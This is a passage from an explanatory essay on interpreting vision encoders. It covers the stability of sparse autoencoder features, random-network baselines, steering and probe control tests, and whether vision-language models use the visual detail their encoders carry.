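where d′ᵢ is the entry paired with dᵢ, and every entry has length 1. Identical dictionaries score 1. These are some of their results for DINOv2, using dictionaries of 2,000 entries.

| Method | Variation explained | Stability | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 | 141.6 |
| Autoencoder with a sparsity penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 | 86.8 |
| Convex matrix factorisation (an older method) | 55.5% | 0.93 | 6.7 |
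| RA-SAE (their remedy) | 89.3% | 0.93 | 5.9 |

Fel and colleagues interpret a stability of about 0.5 as a sign that half the features survive a new run and the rest are replaced. The average can't show this, since it would also be 0.5 if every feature had a cosine of 0.5 with its counterpart in the new run. In both cases, a list of feature names from one run is a poor guide to the next. In their example, the second most important feature for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in another, with a cosine of only 0.58.

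Their remedy limits where dictionary entries can point. An ordinary autoencoder can choose any direction, including ones far from any real activations. RA-SAE builds its dictionary as

D = WC + Λ.

The rows of C are 32,000 typical activations, found by clustering the data. Each row of W holds non-negative weights that add up to 1, so every dictionary entry is a weighted average of typical activations, plus a small correction from Λ. This makes the dictionary much more stable, and it still explains almost as much of the variation.

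The stability score probably makes this remedy look better than it is. The two most stable methods in the table have very low stable ranks, which means roughly that their entries spread over only a few directions. Close matches are easier to find among such entries. The published pseudocode also gives W the same starting values in every run. If the runs share their cluster centres as well, they all start from the same dictionary.

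Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a method that always returned the same arbitrary dictionary would have a stability score of 1. To test accuracy, Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether some feature could signal the presence of each object. Average accuracy was 94% to 96% for RA-SAE, depending on the vision model, and 81% to 83% for TopK. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% of the time with 20, so RA-SAE's lead is more impressive than the raw scores suggest. But the dictionary had as many entries as there were objects, and nobody knows that number for ordinary photographs.

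*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that larger dictionaries tend to share a smaller fraction of their features across seeds, but that features without a match in another run are often interpretable too. Different runs may find different subsets of the features that people could name. This would make the individual labels more credible, but not the claim that any one dictionary lists the layer's contents.

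Labels can also go out of date when developers train a model further. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, trained an autoencoder on CLIP and applied it to a version of CLIP that had been fine-tuned for classification in the standard way. Only 19% of the original features matched, which they describe as the loss of about 80% of the model's concepts. But the autoencoder's reconstructions of the new activations were less accurate than a vector of zeros, so we can't tell from this result whether the model lost those concepts or now represents them along other directions.

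Morelli and colleagues also used the dictionary to guide training, penalising the model for activating features it had not previously used for the same image. The model then matched or exceeded the best existing methods on images unlike its training data. This suggests that the features capture something useful about the model, although a simple penalty on any change in the activations gave most of the benefit.

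### Features in a network that has learned nothing

Researchers can check whether a feature reflects learning by looking for similar features in an untrained network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the resulting features can get scores surprisingly close to the scores for features from a fully trained model.

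The paper gives two possible explanations. The input data may already be a mixture of sparse features, which a random network largely preserves, or the random network may create or strengthen this structure. As an example of the first, patches of blue sky have similar pixels, so even an untrained encoder gives them similar activations, and an autoencoder could devote a feature to them. "Sky" would be an accurate name for this feature even though the network had learned nothing about skies.

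In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) randomized part of the autoencoder instead, fixing either its features' directions or their activation patterns at random values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When a probe used a few features to predict a property, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.69 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

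They also created artificial data from known features. Three of four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of these features while explaining about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can do this because many different sets of directions can add up to nearly the same activations.

These results cast more doubt on the scores than on the features. A feature that scores 0.90 may still reflect something the network has learned, but the score isn't evidence of that if an untrained network or a partly random autoencoder scores nearly as well. Researchers therefore need to report the baseline's score too, and look for features that the baseline doesn't produce.

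### How many curve detectors does a circle need?

Some properties have no natural list of values to label, such as the direction a curve faces, which can be any angle. Suppose a layer represents the direction θ with two activations, cos θ and sin θ. As the curve turns, the activations trace a circle, and no point on it is more of a feature than any other.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study shapes like this circle, which they call concept manifolds. They show that a sparse autoencoder can capture one in two ways. In the global solution, a small group of entries spans the whole shape. Four entries, pointing right, left, up and down, are enough for the circle because any position on it combines at most two of them. In the local solution, the entries divide the shape into tiles, and each entry is active only for a limited range of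 directions.

The size of the dictionary can then determine how many features we count. Suppose only one entry may be active at a time, and the dictionary has eight entries spaced 45 degrees apart. A curve exactly between two of them is 22.5 degrees from the nearest, which leaves

sin²(22.5°) ≈ 0.15,

or 15% of the squared length of the activations, unexplained. With 36 entries, the worst case is 5 degrees, and less than 1% is left over. One dictionary would give us eight curve detectors and the other 36, although the network's own representation is the same circle in both cases.

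Gorton found curve features at orientations for which InceptionV1 had no dedicated unit. These are good evidence that the layer represents those orientations, but they don't show that the network has a separate feature for each one, because an autoencoder would also find them if it divided a continuous range of orientations into pieces.

A tile can still have an accurate label, such as "curve facing about 45 degrees", as long as the label includes the range. Finding the range requires varying the property on both sides of the strongest response. Wang and Ponce did this for cells in the monkey brain by changing the generated images step by step along many directions. After searches that had produced strong firing, 52% of the directions that affected the response gave a bell-shaped curve and 12% gave a steady ramp. After searches that had failed to do so, 25% gave a bell and 36% a ramp. A ramp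 can be one side of a bell whose peak lies outside the images tested, and someone who saw only that side would conclude that more of the property always means more activation.

### Clear labels that don't steer

The tests so far concern what activates a feature. To find out what a feature does, researchers have to change it and run the rest of the network. Ablation removes the feature's contribution aⱼdⱼ from the layer, while steering sets aⱼ to a chosen value. Steering can have striking effects, but Joseph and colleagues found clear effects for only about 11% of the last-layer CLIP features they tested.

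Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well labels match both what features respond to and what they do, using 65,536 features from a late layer of CLIP. An automatic method compared each feature's activity across many images with 1,197 concepts, chose the best match as the label and scored the match. To measure steering, they repeated the white-image test that Pach and colleagues had used with LLaVA, but asked for one word describing the image instead of a poem. The steering score is the similarity between this word and the label. They then split the features at the average of each score.

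| | Steering score above average | Steering score below average |
|---|---|---|
| Label score above average | 18.8% | 19.9% |
| Label score below average | 25.0% | 36.3% |

Features with good labels were only slightly more likely to steer well. Of the features with above-average label scores, 49% also had above-average steering scores, compared with 41% of the others. The exact percentages depend on the researchers' cutoffs, but the relationship is weak, so a clear label is only weak evidence that a feature can control the output.

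Kulkarni and colleagues describe the 25% of features in the lower left as abstract or composite. But these features have high steering scores, which means that LLaVA's word resembled the label, so the label seems to predict their effects better than their activity.

To fix this, they delete the features with the lowest combined scores and train new ones to match concepts the user has chosen. This raised the average interpretability score by 32.1% and the steering score by 14.5%. The new features have reliable names partly because the researchers chose the names first. The new features show that the activations can supply those concepts, but not that the network had a separate feature for each.

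A white image also provides only one context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts, using the language model Gemma 2. If F is the rest of the network and ẑ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, the effect of removing feature j is

F(ẑ − aⱼdⱼ) − F(ẑ).

If F were linear, the effect would always lie along one line and differ only in size. The rest of a transformer isn't linear, and Hoang and colleagues found that few features had such a consistent effect. Features linked to a fact, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects with some structure, though these usually spread over several directions. Features linked to an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, had mostly scattered effects. This makes sense because the correct output depends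 on the word to be copied.

A feature can therefore have an accurate label and affect the output without pushing it in any fixed direction. Vision transformers contain similar non-linear steps, so their features may behave the same way, especially in early layers. Finding out would require repeating the test on images.

Weak effects are hard to interpret. If an autoencoder has divided curves into tiles, removing one tile may change little because its neighbours still carry nearly the same information. The output may also depend on parts of the activations that no labelled feature covers. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes two tests for language models that address these problems by changing many features at once, using two inputs that should produce different answers.

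1. Take the features whose descriptions predict their activity well, and replace their activations with those from the second input. If the answer changes to the second one, these features are sufficient to determine it.
2. Start again, keep the well-described features as they are, and replace all the others. If the answer stays the same, the well-described features include everything the answer needs.

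According to the paper, its descriptions accurately predict when a feature is active, but it is still unclear whether the features have an interpretable causal role.

Tests of this kind have to involve the network itself. Filus and Pokuciński trained a linear probe to predict an image's category from autoencoder features, removed the features with the largest weights for that category, and measured how much accuracy fell. For CLIP, their consistency score predicted this loss better than Pach and colleagues' score did. But the probe reads the features directly, so the result shows what the probe relies on, which may differ from what the network's later layers rely on.

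Even a successful edit to the network needs to be compared with a baseline. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 on causal editing, while trained ones scored 0.72. The edit may work because the chosen features together happen to cover the right part of the activations, whether or not each feature's label is accurate.

### When is a label stored?

A similar question arises for explanations of a network's output in terms of parts of the input. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, examine a method that measures the joint effect of several parts. For two parts, a and b, it is

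I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither),

where v is the network's score for a category when only the listed parts are visible. Suppose a classifier gives "motorbike" a score of 5 when it receives both a headlight and a front wheel, 2 for the wheel alone, 1 for the headlight alone and 0 for neither. The joint effect is 5 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 2. Some researchers had called such combinations concepts that the network encodes.

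The effects of all the combinations add up to the network's score for any function, including an untrained network, so this isn't evidence that the network has learned the combinations. Li and Zhang therefore add four requirements. A few combinations should account for each output, the same ones should recur across images of a category, networks trained separately for the same task should share them, and each should consistently push the output towards a particular category. The trained networks they tested usually met these requirements, with about 20 to 80 important combinations per input. Their tasks were fairly simple, though, and for three-dimensional objects such as motorbikes they used parts people had already marked.

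Similar requirements can help us decide when a network has stored what a label describes, meaning that training has built a detector for it into the weights. The label "wheel", for example, should predict its feature's responses to new images, including weak ones, more accurately than labels for an untrained network's features predict theirs. The feature should also reappear if we retrain the autoencoder, either as one entry or as a group that covers the same range. Changing the feature's activation while the network processes ordinary images should affect the output in the way the label suggests, and by more than a random change of the same size.

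Some features will meet only part of this standard. If a feature predicts wheels in new images but has no effect on the output, that is evidence that the layer carries information about wheels, but not that the network relies on that information. If the inspector of a driving system has seen only that the feature's top 20 images show wheels, the name "wheel" summarizes only those 20 images.

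## Does the network use the detail that can be decoded?

A feature can predict whether a new image contains wheels and still have no effect on a network's output. The same is true of any other information in a layer, including the detail that makes a reconstruction look good.

### Tree rings and beavers

Whether a layer represents information that nothing uses depends on what "represent" means. Onoo and colleagues outline two philosophical accounts. On the informational account, which they trace to Fred Dretske's 1981 work, a state represents what it carries information about. On Ruth Millikan's 1989 account, what a state represents depends on its function for the system that uses it.

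The number of rings in a trunk carries information about the tree's age, so on the simplest informational account the rings represent the age. On Millikan's account they don't, because nothing in the tree acts on the number. A signal can also represent something on her account while carrying little information about it. Her example is a beaver that slaps the water with its tail, which makes other beavers take cover. Even if most slaps are false alarms, a slap represents danger on her account, because taking cover helps the other beavers only when there is danger.

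A hospital that shares a scan classifier's activations needs to know what information they contain, since a contractor can extract detail that the classifier never uses. An inspector predicting how a driving system will behave needs to know what information its later layers use. Onoo and colleagues define what activations represent as whatever a chosen method recovers from them. That definition applies to the hospital's question if the method is an outside decoder, and to the inspector's if the method is the rest of the network.

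### A colour probe with a perfect score

Take the two units from the earlier toy example, A = r + d and B = r − d, where r is how round an object is and d is how red it is. Suppose an object classifier computes its score for "ball" from them as

A + B = 2r.

A linear probe for colour can compute (A − B)/2 = d and identify every object's colour correctly. But making an object redder raises A and lowers B by the same amount, which leaves the score for "ball" unchanged, so that score doesn't use the colour the layer carries. If the classifier also computes a score for "tomato" from A alone, that score is r + d and does use colour. The probe would give the same result with or without the tomato score, because it doesn't involve the later layers.

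Changing a detail in the image can give a first indication of whether a real classifier uses it. Changing the hue of the apple in Dosovitskiy and Brox's photograph changed AlexNet's answer, so colour mattered for at least that image.

### Giving words random tags

A probe's success may not even reveal much about the activations, because the probe may have learned the task itself. With enough data, a large enough probe could detect wheels from the raw pixels alone.

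Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on vectors from ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence, to pick the word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

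| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes seem equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise random tags almost as well as it predicts real ones. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

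Photographs don't recur the way words do, so a control task for images has to assign random labels by some other property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns them by the shortcut a probe is most likely to use, in that case the activations' position in a chain of reasoning. For a colour probe, the obvious shortcut is the object's category, since a probe can output "yellow" for a banana by recognising the fruit, without detecting any colour. One control would give each category a random colour, and another would shuffle the true colours among photographs of the same category. If a probe does much better with the true colours than with the shuffled ones, it must be using more than the category to identify colour.

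Control scores can be hard to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48% on random tags, although other tests in the paper had suggested that it was highly selective. To look up a random tag, a probe needs the word's identity, which the activations carry. Part of the control score may therefore reflect the activations.

### Erasing the colour

Even a very selective probe shows only that the activations hold a property in an accessible form. Researchers can test whether the network uses the property by erasing it from the activations and running the rest of the network. The procedure for colour in an object classifier goes like this.

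1. Train a linear probe for colour on the layer's activations z. Let w be its weight vector, scaled to length 1.
2. Remove that direction from the activations of every image: z′ = z − (w·z)w.
3. Train a new probe on z′. If it still does better than chance, remove its direction as well, and repeat until no new probe does.
4. Run the later layers on what is left and compare the classifier's answers with the original ones.

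In the toy example, the probe's direction is (1, −1)/√2, and removing it leaves both units with the value r. No probe can now recover the colour, but the score for "ball" is still 2r. The score for "tomato" falls from r + d to r, so a red tomato and a grey ball, both with r = 1, get the same "tomato" score.

Both checks are necessary. If a new probe can still read the colour, the later layers may be able to read it too, so unchanged answers don't show that the network ignores colour. Some of the new probes should be non-linear, because the later layers are non-linear and could use colour in a form that a weighted sum misses. In a vision transformer, researchers also have to erase the colour from every token, including registers, because tokens can hold information about other patches.

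A change in the classifier's answers after erasure can also mislead. Suppose nearly all the red objects in the probe's training images are tomatoes. The probe may have found a direction that partly represents "tomato", and erasing it would damage the classifier even if colour played no role. Training the probe on images that show every kind of object in every colour reduces this problem. Erasing the same number of random directions shows how much damage to expect from erasing that many directions, whatever they represent.

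If the classifier gives the same answers without the colour, it didn't need colour for those images. It might still rely on colour when an object's shape is hard to make out, so the test images should include some blurred or partly hidden objects.

### Six tasks, with and without a language model

In a vision-language model, much of the processing that uses image detail happens outside the network that encodes the image. A vision encoder turns the image into patch tokens, a small network called a projector converts these into vectors that a language model can process alongside words, and the language model answers a question about the image. If the answer is wrong, researchers can check whether the correct answer can be decoded from the encoder's activations.

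Fu, Bonnen and colleagues did this in *Hidden in plain sight* (2025) for four encoders: DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and a transformer trained to classify ImageNet. They connected each encoder to the language model Vicuna without changing the encoder's weights. The direct readout needed no training except for depth, which required a trained decoder. To match points between two images, for example, they chose the candidate point whose activations had the highest cosine similarity to those at the reference point. The "blind" column gives the score when the model received a blank image. All scores are averages over the four encoders.

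| Task | Guessing | Direct readout | Vision-language model | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point between two views of one scene | 25% | 67.6% | 22.1% | 24.5% |
| Match a part between two objects of one kind | 25% | 43.5% | 28.3% | 30.7% |
| Match parts with the same use, such as handles | 25% | 33.4% | 16.3% | 15.8% |
| Choose the nearer of two objects | 50% | 86.2% | 64.5% | 60.5% |
| Match paintings by style | 50% | 73.1% | 50.6% | 43.8% |
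| Find the odd one out among views of objects | about 33% | 54.3% | 31.9% | 31.0% |

The models did little better with the image than without it, and slightly worse on two tasks. Fu and colleagues then looked for where the failure occurred. The readouts still mostly worked on image tokens inside the projector and the language model, so the detail had survived that far. Adding trainable vectors to the prompt helped only a little. Fine-tuning the language model helped more on most tasks than fine-tuning the same number of weights in the encoder or the projector. The researchers conclude that the language model is the bottleneck, because it makes poor use of accessible visual information and relies on its own biases, such as favouring certain answer letters.

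The readouts have an advantage over the language model because a researcher has already specified which points to compare and how. The model has to find the marked points and work out what the question requires, so the gap includes any difficulty it has with the question. The gap still counts against the idea that the model uses whatever its encoder makes available, but it doesn't measure how much visual detail the model ignores in general.

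### Pedals and squiggles

Vicuna dates from 2023, so newer models might have closed the gap. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, repeated the matching test with Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3. They separated parts that have a common name, such as a bicycle's pedal, from points that don't, such as the joint between two frame tubes. They also compared familiar shapes with randomly generated squiggles. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, where guessing would give 25%.

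| What the model had to match | Better of two ways of answering | Direct readout |
|---|---|---|
| Named parts | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Unnamed points | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Familiar shapes | 99.9% | 100% |
| Squiggles | 57.1% | 86.1% |

The readout comes from whichever layer of the language model worked best, which somewhat inflates its score. Even so, the gap nearly disappears for things with names and remains large for things without them. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered its score on squiggles from 57.1% to 37.7%. Shahgir and colleagues think the models match things by naming them, and invent unreliable descriptions when there is no name.

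They supported this by reading image tokens as words, a technique called the *logit lens*. A language model's last step multiplies a vector by a matrix to score every entry in its vocabulary. Applying that step to an image token in an earlier layer gives the words closest to the token. For a star, the closest words changed from unrelated ones to "triangle", then "pointed", then "star". Squiggles produced fewer distinct words. A vision encoder alone contains no words, but here the activations for an image correspond to an entry in a vocabulary. This comes closer to a stored label than an autoencoder feature that a researcher has named.

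These words seem to matter for the answers. When Shahgir and colleagues taught the models made-up names for squiggles, the models got better at matching the squiggles. Training on the matching task worked even better, although the squiggles' tokens were then harder to tell apart as words. So the language model can use labels to work with the image, but it can also learn to compare visual detail more directly.

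### A red light and the answer "green"

The logit lens can also be used to estimate how often a model gets an object's colour wrong despite encoding the right one. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs. In one example, the traffic light is red and the model answers "green".

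For each image token on the object, the researchers ranked the vocabulary and calculated the share of competing colours that ranked below the correct one. If "red" ranks above eight of ten other colours, the score is 0.8. A small classifier combined the scores from all layers to decide whether evidence for "red" was present, and another probe checked for evidence of the object. The image comes before the question in these models' input, so the image tokens can't have picked up the colour from the question.

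By this measure, the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since the probe makes mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Let μ be the true share of errors with the evidence present, n the share in which the probe finds none, and q the rate at which it finds none when there really is none. Those last cases alone make up (1 − μ)q of all errors, so n is at least that large, and

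μ ≥ 1 − n/q.

Nobody can measure q directly. Veikherman and colleagues added noise to the object, measured how often the probe then found no evidence, and assumed that q is at least that high. This gave lower bounds of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen, which depend on that assumption.

They then increased the attention that the text tokens pay to the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis because it comes from changing the model's processing and observing the effect on its answers. But about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, so increasing attention to the object is often not enough. *Seeing but Not Believing* similarly reports that deeper layers often attend to the right region even when the answer is wrong.

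### Where the encoder is at fault

Other studies find that the encoder is part of the problem. According to *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), the language model loses information about fine-grained categories and counts, but the encoders capture little about how objects are arranged.

The language model can also improve the visual representations it receives. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) matched parts between objects using vectors from LLaVA-OneVision. Accuracy rose from 36.9% with the projector's output to 46.1% with the best vectors inside the language model. Before it was trained as part of this model, the original SigLIP encoder reached 41.6%. On three segmentation tasks, however, the original encoder did better than anything inside the language model. In a third of questions about art style, the language model contained the right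 information but did not use it in its answer.

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that a linear probe could read the positions of points in a chart with 100% accuracy from the encoder, but less accurately from every layer of the language model. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) warns against treating this difference as lost information, since the later layers may hold the positions in a form that the probe can't read.

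More training can close some gaps without a new design. *VLM3* reports raising a standard vision-language model's depth accuracy from 0.84 to 0.90, matching specialised vision models. Poor use of depth therefore results from how developers have trained these models rather than from a fixed limit. But the problem persists in recent models. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B scored 57.0% on a task about the symmetry of silhouettes, both with and without the images. Two other models also scored the same either way.

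### One encoder, many consumers

One could object that calling information "unused" makes little sense for a frozen encoder shared by many systems, because one system may need detail that another ignores. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, a depth decoder given DINOv2's activations identified the nearer object 88.7% of the time. A vision-language model built on the same encoder was right 65.3% of the time, and 59.7% without the image. The decoder therefore used the depth information, while the vision-language model used little of it, if any.

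The objection is right that information can only be called "unused" relative to a particular consumer and task. An erasure test on an object classifier can show that this classifier doesn't need colour, but a system that sorts fruit by ripeness might still need it. We can't count every possible consumer, though, because anything decodable could be useful to some system that someone might build, and "used" would then mean the same as "decodable". An inspector needs to know what information is used by the system that is actually driving the car.

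So what the activations represent may depend on which system uses them. DINOv2's tokens would represent depth for the depth decoder but hardly at all for Vicuna. A reconstruction decoder may use a layer as a picture while a language model uses the same layer as a source of words.

One objection to this view is that an encoder with nothing attached would represent nothing, however well its activations distinguish one image from another. Another is that two laboratories could run the same encoder on the same photograph and get identical activations, yet have to say that the activations represent different things if they connected the encoder to different systems. Whether a layer holds pictures or labels would also depend on which system uses the layer's activations, so the question would have no general answer.

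It is also unclear which consumers should count. A probe reads the activations too, so if probes count, training one is enough to make the activations represent whatever it detects. Excluding networks used only to examine the activations would avoid this, but a depth decoder built as a laboratory test can later be used to steer a robot. Millikan's account has a further difficulty. On that account, the producer and consumer of a signal should have adapted to each other, but with a frozen encoder only the consumer adapts. The informational account avoids these problems because connecting a new network doesn't change what information the activations carry. But on that account, the colour in the ball example is represented even though the score for "ball" never depends on it.

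## Which tests tell the possibilities apart?

A test can help decide between a picture, a set of labels and a distributed code only if they would produce different results. Several well-known tests don't meet this condition, because researchers designed them to answer other questions, such as how much information a layer holds.

Predictions for a layer of patch tokens are easier to compare if each view is stated strictly. If the layer is a picture, each token describes its own patch, and later layers treat neighbouring patches as neighbours. If it holds labels, a short list of accurately named features accounts for each token. If it is a distributed code, the information is in patterns that neither positions nor a short list of names can separate.

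| Test | Picture | Labels | Distributed code | Does it decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction with controls | Faithful image | Faithful image, if the lists hold enough | Faithful image | No: all three agree |
| Metamers | Differ from the original only in fine detail | May look very different | May look very different | Only against a picture |
| Moving or exchanging patches | The content moves with its token, and the rest of the scene stays the same | Same as a picture, if each patch has its own list | Other parts of the scene change too | Only against a distributed code |
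| Splitting into features | Features for scraps of edge and colour | Few features per patch, with accurate names and little left over | A large remainder, or features that no name fits | Yes, if someone tests the names |
| Erasing a property | Answers change if the network uses the property | Answers change if the network uses the property | Answers change if the network uses the property | No: all three agree |

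Reconstruction and erasure tests can't tell the three formats apart, because any of them can hold a detail and pass it on to later layers. Metamers are evidence against the picture format only if they look very different from the original.

A useful test is to take a token from a position that a dog covers in one image and put it at the same position in another image. If the layer holds a picture, part of a dog should appear at that position and nowhere else. Reordering the tokens isn't useful in a standard transformer, because each token carries its own position.

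Splitting tokens into features reveals nothing about layout if the researcher uses an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, prove this for the usual training objective. Let H hold an image's tokens, one per row, let Z hold their features, and let D be the dictionary. If P shuffles the rows, then

loss(PZ, D; PH) = loss(Z, D; H).

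The loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each token, so the order of the tokens doesn't affect it. Scattering the tokens of a dog across the grid would therefore not change how well an autoencoder splits them.

A method can reconstruct activations accurately and still attach names to the wrong parts of an image. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) describes a method that starts with named concepts and learns a direction for each. On a vision transformer it reached a reconstruction accuracy of 0.98, but many concepts attached to the background or the object's outline instead of the named part. Concepts defined by colour or texture did better. For example, "yellow peel" attached to the banana.

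### Twelve kilobytes of feature numbers

People may expect a list of labels to be too short to rebuild an image. To see whether this is right, suppose an autoencoder has 49,152 features, of which 32 are active at each of 256 patches. Picking 32 features in order takes 32 × log₂(49,152) ≈ 499 bits. The order doesn't matter, which saves log₂(32!) ≈ 118 bits, so the number of bits needed to say which features are active is

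log₂ [49,152! / (32! × 49,120!)] ≈ 381 bits per patch.

For 256 patches, that comes to about 97,500 bits, or 12 kilobytes. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, this is about 1.5 bits per pixel, which is enough for a reasonably good JPEG. Adding 4 bits per feature to record how strongly it is active would bring the total to about 16 kilobytes.

These values are illustrative, but researchers use similar ones. An autoencoder in *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) has 64 of its 49,152 features active per token, which gives about 701 bits. The patch autoencoders in *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) average 32 active features out of 16,384 at each of 256 patches, or about 10.6 kilobytes per image.

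Image compressors need less data. SD-VAE stores an image as 4,096 numbers, which take 8 kilobytes at 16 bits each. *DecQ* (2026) reports a PSNR of 26.9 decibels for SD-VAE's reconstructions, while *DINO-Tok* (2025) reports 24.4. The system in *FeaTok* (2026) gives each of 256 patches a "list" with only one entry, chosen from 65,536 codes, and adds one code for the whole image, for a total of 514 bytes. A decoder turns these codes into pixels, though it may invent some of the detail because its training includes an adversarial loss.

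A list of features for each patch could therefore hold as much information as a compressed photograph, so good reconstruction doesn't refute the label view. If the hospital in the earlier example sent its contractor only the numbers of the active features, it might still be sending a compressed scan.

The 12 kilobytes are an upper limit, because the calculation treats every set of 32 features as equally likely. In real images, some features usually occur together and neighbouring patches often share features, so the actual information content is lower, though the calculation doesn't show by how much. Mencattini and colleagues found that a patch's neighbours predict its activations better than the same number of random patches from the same image.

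A good reconstruction from a feature list doesn't support the label view by itself either. JPEG describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, most of which usually have a strength of zero. The result is also a short list of features with strengths, but the wave patterns don't label anything in the scene. An autoencoder's features might work the same way, with many standing for scraps of texture that have no everyday name.

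### One image from the features, another from the leftovers

The most direct test is to split the activations and look at what each part contains. An autoencoder divides a token z into

z = ẑ + e,

where ẑ is the sum of the active features and e is what they leave out, which *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls the SAE error. A researcher would decode one image from ẑ alone and another from e alone, then compare both with the original and with an image decoded from z.

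Nobody seems to have published both images for a vision encoder. Gu and colleagues come closest. They trained autoencoders on the second-to-last layer of DINOv3 and SigLIP2, changed one feature at a time, and turned the edited tokens into images with the RAEv2 decoder. To multiply the activation a of a feature with direction d by γ, they computed

z′ = z + (γ − 1)ad.

This keeps e, the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, in the token so that reconstruction errors don't show up in the image along with the edit. The direct test would need to make those errors visible.

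Gu and colleagues' edited images help identify what a feature responds to. In one case, photographs suggested that a feature responded to pale tail feathers, but it could also have responded to the tail's pose or to birds in flight. Strengthening the feature turned the tail white. They then asked a language model to predict which of two similar photographs would activate a feature more. On bird photographs encoded by DINOv3, the model was right 73.0% of the time when given examples with high and low activations, and 74.8% when also given the edited images. Adding the edited images improved accuracy in seven of eight such comparisons, by at most 1.8 percentage points.

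When they ran the edited images through the encoder again, the chosen feature had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Either the decoder often fails to render what a single feature contributes, or the encoder doesn't map the rendered change back to the same feature. Either problem would also make an image decoded from features alone harder to interpret.

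In a related experiment on the image generator SDXL Turbo, *One-Step is Enough* (2024) took what one block adds to the activations and replaced it with an autoencoder's reconstruction, which used 10 of 5,120 features at each position. The generated images changed only slightly. But the rest of the generator still had its usual activations, so the experiment doesn't show that 10 features per position can represent an image.

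The full test requires a separate decoder for each kind of input. When Du and colleagues trained a decoder on the sum of 23 layers and then gave it the sum of only seven, its PSNR fell from 27.0 to 12.5 decibels. A decoder trained on the seven-layer sum reached 22.6, so most of the loss came from using the wrong decoder. Similarly, a poor image from ẑ might only mean that the decoder wasn't trained on such input. The decoder's size probably matters less. In *DINO-Tok*, enlarging the decoder from 125 to 268 million weights raised the PSNR of images decoded from deep DINO features only slightly, from 19.44 to 19.56.

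A good image from e would be easy to misread, because the leftovers can reveal the features. In the earlier example of an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty λ, a wheel of strength 2 gets an activation of 2 − λ/2. The remainder is λ/2 in the wheel direction, and a decoder trained on remainders can learn that this faint trace means a wheel. It could then draw the wheel correctly, even though the features had captured it too. A better measure of what the features miss is the gain from adding the leftovers:

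G = S(z) − S(ẑ),

where S is the similarity between the original and the image decoded from each input. If G is close to zero, the features hold nearly everything the decoder can use.

The size of e also depends on the autoencoder. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports a residual of 0.39 for the base-size DINOv2 when 32 of the autoencoder's 8,192 features are active, and 0.30 when 128 are active. A perfect reconstruction would have a residual of zero. Quadrupling the number of active features therefore removes less than a quarter of the residual.

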